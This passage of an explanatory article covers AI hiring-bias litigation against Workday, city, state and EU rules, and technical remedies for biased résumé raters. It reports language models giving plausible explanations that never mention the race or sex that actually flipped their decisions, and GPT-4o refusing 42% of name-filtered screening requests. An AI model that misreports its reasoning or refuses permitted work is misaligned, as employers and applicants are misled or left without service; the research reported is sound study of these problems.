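Between those rulings, on June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's request to dismiss the latest version of the complaint, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Claims under California law can continue because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff can also pursue a claim that the software used signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Lin did not decide whether the remaining claims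 are true.

Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that it rigorously tests its products (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Even if the first statement is true, the technology could still penalize proxies for those traits.

Outsiders can't check the tests. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to obtain that data on demand. The judge did order Workday to produce its workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits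 On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay confidential. Vendors may therefore run more tests but publish fewer of the results.

### What 100 rejections can prove

Mobley's record of rejections can't show discrimination by itself. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, a rate of 7.6%. At that rate, the chance that 100 independent applications would all fail is about 1 in 2,700. But an applicant with a 2% chance at each job would fail 100 times in a row 13% of the time, and some of the millions of applicants certainly have chances that low.

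The plaintiffs need something like an outcome audit by age, which is hard to do without age data. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings, in which Workday argues that for most of those who joined there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

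The three features in dispute are Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, and each employer decides which to switch on. Sellers cites a figure of about 1.1 billion applications that employers rejected using Workday's software, but that figure doesn't show how many of the applicants one of these features had rated.

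Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is sensible but weak, because when almost every application fails, a feature that cut someone's chances from 4% to 3% would produce nearly the same number of rejections. Comparing recommendation rates for older and younger applicants would reveal much more.

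Lin will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually. Her ruling on the collective would not decide whether the software discriminates.

### City and state laws

Local Law 144 has required an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools in New York City since July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, two of the main subjects of the Workday case.

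For tools that give scores, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. This can make a strict cutoff look safer than it is. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and men score 0.25 standard deviations higher on average. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer instead sets a cutoff for interviews that 5% of women meet, 8.2% of men meet it, and the ratio is 0.61.

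A vendor may supply data from several employers for one audit. The city's worked example appears to merge all of it, but Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating separately for each position. They also cite research that found the law had limited effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement had been ineffective from July 2023 to June 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The city agency had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. It agreed to most of the recommended changes. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

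Some states have gone further than requiring audits. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect (HB 3773), so an applicant there doesn't have to prove intent. The law keeps a form of disparate-impact liability at the state level while federal agencies abandon it.

Part of Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. An employer can no longer defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state, but it does not create a new kind of discrimination. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, although testing doesn't guarantee protection. The law covers tools whose output "meaningfully alters" an employment decision. Employers may dispute whether a recommendation does so, but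 people mostly followed biased recommendations in an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which suggests that it often can. Fuller duties to notify applicants begin in October 2027.

Colorado's broad 2024 AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Mills describes reasonable care as the current standard but doesn't distinguish between the two laws' provisions, so an employer should rely on the text of the new law rather than summaries of the old one.

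### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates hiring software mainly through duties that apply before anyone complains. Its AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Companies that develop these systems must manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Employers that use the systems must assign people to oversee them and tell applicants that the systems are being used. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so each developer must decide how large a disparity it will accept and be able to justify that decision.

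Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on August 2, 2026, the date in the Act as originally passed. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027, so a company should check the Act's current text to see when they apply.

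## Correcting a rater that has learned a prejudice

An employer that finds a prejudice in its rater can change the training data, the training procedure or the output. If somebody else trained the model, as with most language models, the employer can change the prompt and sometimes the model's internal signals. Blinding, better labels and exploration can also help. Unlike blinding, most of the remedies below require somebody to know the sex or race of at least some applicants.

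### Reweighting past examples

Reweighting makes some past examples count for more than others, so that men and women in the training data have the same success rate. The employer described earlier hired 30% of 800 men and 20% of 200 women, or 28% of everyone. At that overall rate, it would have hired 56 women instead of 40, so each hired woman gets a weight of 56/40, or 1.4. The same calculation gives the other weights.

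| | Actual number | Number at a 28% hire rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 240 | 224 | 0.93 |
| Men rejected | 560 | 576 | 1.03 |
| Women hired | 40 | 56 | 1.40 |
| Women rejected | 160 | 144 | 0.90 |

During training, the program multiplies each person's error by that person's weight. The weighted hire rate is now 28% with or without the word "women's", so the model's penalty for the word falls from −0.46 to zero. Adding women's résumés until the numbers are equal would not remove the penalty. It was still −0.33 with 500 men and 500 women when each group's hire rate was unchanged.

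Reweighting can also preserve most of a legitimate preference. In the earlier example, a blinded model learned the same 10-point penalty for a career break at companies A and B, although A's recruiters preferred men and only B's disliked breaks. Reweighting removes the penalty at company A but leaves about 9 points of it at company B.

Reweighting works much less well when recruiters are prejudiced against only some women. Suppose they interview half of all applicants except women with a career break, of whom they interview a quarter. A blinded model learns a 20-point penalty for a break, and reweighting reduces it only to 17. The weights equalize the overall interview rates of men and women, but the prejudice was only against women with a career break.

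Reweighting also can't change which women the employer hired. If recruiters chose those 40 women for poor reasons, the model now learns those reasons from examples weighted 40% more heavily.

### Penalizing a gap during training

A builder can instead make disparity costly to the training program, which then minimizes

error + λ × (gap in average scores)².

Here λ (lambda) sets the price of a gap. The example with 400 applicants and softball shows the effect.

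| λ | Weight for softball | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 78 |
| 100 | −0.10 | 79 |
| 900 | −0.02 | 81.2 |
| Softball removed | 0 | 82 |

The cost in accuracy is small, and since "accuracy" here means agreement with recruiters who preferred men, the employer may not mind losing it.

However, a softball player with the certificate still misses the cutoff of 0.50, because she scores 0.45 when λ is 100 and 0.49 when it is 900. The gap in average scores has shrunk by nine-tenths, but the gap in selection rates is still 50 points. A builder should therefore penalize the gap in whatever the employer will act on, or set a firm limit on it, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

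A model that stays within a limit during training may exceed it later. Pymetrics trained at least some of its models under such limits, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions. The share was 16.7% for computer and mathematical jobs and 3.1% for sales. One possible reason is that pymetrics trained its models on data from current employees and random profiles, which may differ from the data of later applicants.

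This is the closest thing to a recent evaluation of a correction in real hiring, but it isn't a controlled test. Nobody has published results for the same models without the limits, so the gaps might have been much worse without them.

A limit can also lead the training program to use stand-ins for sex if the finished rule is not allowed to use sex itself. In Lipton and colleagues' simulation, the rule began to reward long hair.

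### Separate cutoffs and re-ranking

The employer can also leave the model unchanged and use its scores differently. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and men score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. A single cutoff that passes 50 women passes 89 men. To pass about 70 of each, the employer lowers the cutoff for women by 0.17 standard deviations and raises it for men by 0.13. About 20 more women and 20 fewer men then pass.

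The scores alone don't show whether the 0.3 gap comes from prejudice in the model or a real difference between the candidates. If the model underrates every woman by that amount, the separate cutoffs restore the result that an unprejudiced model would have given. If the scores are accurate, the 20 men were better candidates than the 20 women who replaced them, by about 0.15 standard deviations on average.

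Re-ranking does something similar for an ordered list. The best-documented case is LinkedIn, which added it to the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method, which fills the list one place at a time, with a target share for each sex.

1. If a sex has fewer people so far than its target share, rounded down, the program adds that sex's best remaining candidate.
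2. Otherwise it adds the highest scorer left, unless that person's sex has already reached its share, rounded up.

With a target of 40% women, a list of six might change like this:

| Place | Ranked by score | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | Man, 90 | Woman, 86 |
| 4 | Man, 88 | Man, 90 |
| 5 | Woman, 86 | Woman, 80 |
| 6 | Woman, 80 | Man, 88 |

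A recruiter who reads only the first five now sees two women instead of one. The man who scored 88 drops out of view.

For each search, LinkedIn set the target sex ratio to that of everyone who matched the recruiter's criteria. In 2018 it ran a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom got re-ranked results. The proportion of searches in which both sexes had at least their target share at every point in the list rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the underrepresented sex typically had about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and 99% with it. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and got about as many positive replies, so LinkedIn extended the method to all users of the tool.

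This experiment was run on a product in use, which is rare in this field. But it counted messages, so it doesn't show whether the people contacted were hired or how they did in their jobs. Using this target also means treating the recruiter's search criteria as a fair test of who is qualified. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience, women without it don't count toward the target.

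Geyik and colleagues preferred to adjust the model's output because the same step works with any model, including a later replacement, and because they found it easier than removing bias from the data or the training. However, re-ranking keeps the model's order within each sex. If the model is poor at telling which women would do well, the employer gets more women but not those most likely to do well.

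### Telling a language model to ignore race and sex

Gao and colleagues found racial gaps in both directions, so a correction has to fit the particular language model. An adjustment that raised Black applicants' acceptance rate by 2 points would roughly cancel the gap against them in GPT-3.5-turbo, but in Llama-3.1-8B, which already favored them by 3 points, it would widen the gap to 5.

Adding an instruction to the prompt seems to avoid this problem, since "do not discriminate" applies in either direction. It is also easy to do and works with models whose weights are secret. Early tests were encouraging, but in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the benefit disappeared with more realistic prompts.

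Researchers gave models real résumés from information technology, changing only the names and other signs of race and sex. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. With a simple prompt, the racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. When these details were Meta's, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged across the four instructions, and 15 with a single instruction. The gaps consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

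The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, so that language probably explains little of the difference. A change in overall strictness may partly explain the gaps. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details, which put many more candidates near the borderline, where a small preference can change the answer.

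Asking a model for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. It largely removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models and found that asking for reasons tended to increase bias, with large differences between models.

The reasons a model gives for its decisions don't reveal the prejudice either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of technical experience and transferable skills, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker as too military and dated in format. A manager who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

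Instructions were also weak in other experiments. In the Japanese experiment, Hoffstedde and colleagues told models to ignore the candidate's name and sex, with no meaningful overall effect. The preference for women shrank somewhat in three models and grew in Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the names worked much better, but GPT-4o then refused to answer 42% of the requests, apparently because the filtered text triggered its safety filter.

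An instruction can reduce a gap between groups and still make individual decisions worse. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared models' answers on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans and promotions, with and without race and sex in the text. Including race and sex typically changed the odds of a yes from the small model Qwen2.5-7B by a factor of about 4. When the researchers told the model to ignore race and sex, gaps between groups mostly narrowed, but the factor rose to about 12.

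An alternative was to let the model remove race and sex from the question and send it to a fresh copy of itself, which couldn't respond to information it didn't have. When told to ignore race and sex, the models used this option in fewer than a third of cases, and they often left "he" or "she" in the text. An employer can remove these details itself, although other cues on the résumé will remain.

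### Editing a model's internal signals

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correlate with a person's race or sex, and a program can neutralize them while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps.

1. They ran the model on invented cases that differed in race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group.
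2. They subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction, u, that separates the groups. They rescaled it to a length of 1.
3. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. For every new activation v, they moved the part that lies along u to the midpoint.

The last step is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, b is 2. A résumé at 2.8 and another at 1.1 both move to 2, and everything at right angles to u stays as it was. The researchers applied this at every layer of the model and every piece of the text.

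The edit reduced the average gap across the four instructions to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It worked on résumés even though the invented cases were of a different kind. It also reduced gaps between members of alumni groups from historically Black colleges, such as Howard and Morehouse, and members of those from colleges such as Georgetown and Emory. Results for single instructions were less consistent, and with one of them Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points.

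The edit changed more than the gap. The table shows acceptance rates in the Meta test, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% | 59% | 67% | 67% |

In Mistral, nearly all of the change came from a lower acceptance rate for Black candidates. In Gemma, both groups' acceptance rates rose by more than was needed to close the gap. After the correction, an employer would have to reset its cutoff and check that the model still picks good candidates, which the experiment did not test. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

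Employers who rent a closed model can't make such an edit, because it requires access to the model's weights. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a paper on a related technique, warns that race or sex can be entangled with content the task needs, and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection. The same tools can also push a model toward a trait instead of away from it.

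### The dispute over group-aware correction

Most of these remedies use group membership at some point, which supporters say is unavoidable. If recruiters marked women down by 5 points and a model learned to do the same, a woman who scores 60 is as qualified as a man who scores 65. Applying one cutoff to both would look neutral but preserve the prejudice. Supporters therefore argue that the correction removes an error and gives women no advantage.

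Opponents reply that applicants are individuals, and that a man who loses his place to a separate cutoff didn't make the old decisions but is treated worse because he is a man. The US Justice Department now takes this position on race. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that even a neutral-looking step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It adds that nearly every hiring process affects some group unequally, so liability for unequal effects gives employers a constant reason to consider race.

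Both sides cite the 2009 Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled that the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit, so discarding the results was unlawful.

The Office of Legal Counsel treats the case as proof that disparate-impact law pushes employers into discrimination. Former EEOC leaders disagree, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Court has long treated the bans on intentional and unintentional discrimination as compatible, and that the Justice Department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

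Much of the disagreement is about what evidence an employer has about the scores. Suppose an employer interviews a random sample of applicants without looking at their scores, and finds that women who scored 60 do as well as men who scored 65. Adding 5 points to women's scores then makes the predictions more accurate, like correcting a faulty scale. If the employer knows only that women score lower, it can't tell whether adding 5 points would remove a prejudice or introduce one. Few employers have evidence like that from the interviews. Some people would also object in principle to scoring men and women by different rules, and evidence can't settle that objection.

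### What US law permits

Title VII, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using "different cutoff scores", or otherwise altering the results because of an applicant's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991 to stop "race norming", which converted each person's test score into a rank within their own racial group. The list of protected traits doesn't include age or disability, which other laws cover.

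The provision describes separate cutoffs like those for men and women in the example above. It doesn't mention résumé raters, and it is unclear whether a résumé score counts as an employment-related test, but an employer would take a large risk by assuming that it doesn't. Re-ranking by sex might also count as altering the results.

Reweighting and training penalties are further from what the law's wording prohibits, because the finished model can apply one formula to everyone and nobody changes a score afterward, but they are not clearly legal. By the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, a builder who chose a penalty to change the racial balance would still have discriminated. The majority in *Ricci*, however, said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it fairly for everyone.

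Some specialists have read the 1991 ban more narrowly. Course notes in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* say that it targets after-the-fact adjustments made only to eliminate adverse impact, and that employers may use group membership when doing so improves prediction without increasing adverse impact. This reading would permit the 5-point correction backed by interviews. But the provision contains no such exception, and course notes are weak support for a hiring policy.

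On June 30, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind guidelines from 1979, as Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports. The guidelines described when employers could voluntarily take race or sex into account to address past discrimination or an imbalance, for example after an analysis had found adverse impact. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that an employer can no longer defend itself by saying it relied on the guidelines in good faith.

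An employer can face a legal claim for leaving a gap between groups' ratings in place, and another for closing it by treating applicants differently according to their group. The remedies with the least legal risk are probably those that improve the rater for everyone, such as dropping a feature unrelated to the job or replacing a training label that reflects old prejudice.

### Dropping the model

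None of these corrections helps much if the scores don't predict performance. Suppose scores and performance follow bell curves and the employer takes the top 5% by score. On average, the people selected will perform better than the average applicant by 2.06 standard deviations times the correlation between score and performance. That is a large gain of 0.62 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.3, but only 0.04, which hardly anyone would notice, if it is 0.02. If men also score 0.3 standard deviations higher than women on average, women pass at 56% of men's rate whichever correlation holds.

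The weaker rater gives the employer almost no benefit to justify that disparity. Separate cutoffs would make the selection more balanced but no better than a lottery, and a lottery would not mark down résumés for containing the word "women's". Amazon's tool seems to have been almost this weak, since its recommendations were almost random. Even if the team had removed every prejudiced term, it would still not have had a useful rater.

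Employers may not know how well their raters predict success at work. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether pymetrics' games predict it, and they cite earlier critics who doubt that such scores can. An employer should probably find out before paying for a correction.

Dropping a rater doesn't remove prejudice from hiring, because recruiters then make the decisions. Li and colleagues estimate that the people their model picked were about three times as likely to be hired as those recruiters picked, but fewer of the model's picks were Black or Hispanic. An employer with a rater like that would lose a good deal by abandoning it, so it has more reason to try correcting it first. Before deciding, it should run the same paired-résumé test on its own recruiters, who may be more or less prejudiced than the model.
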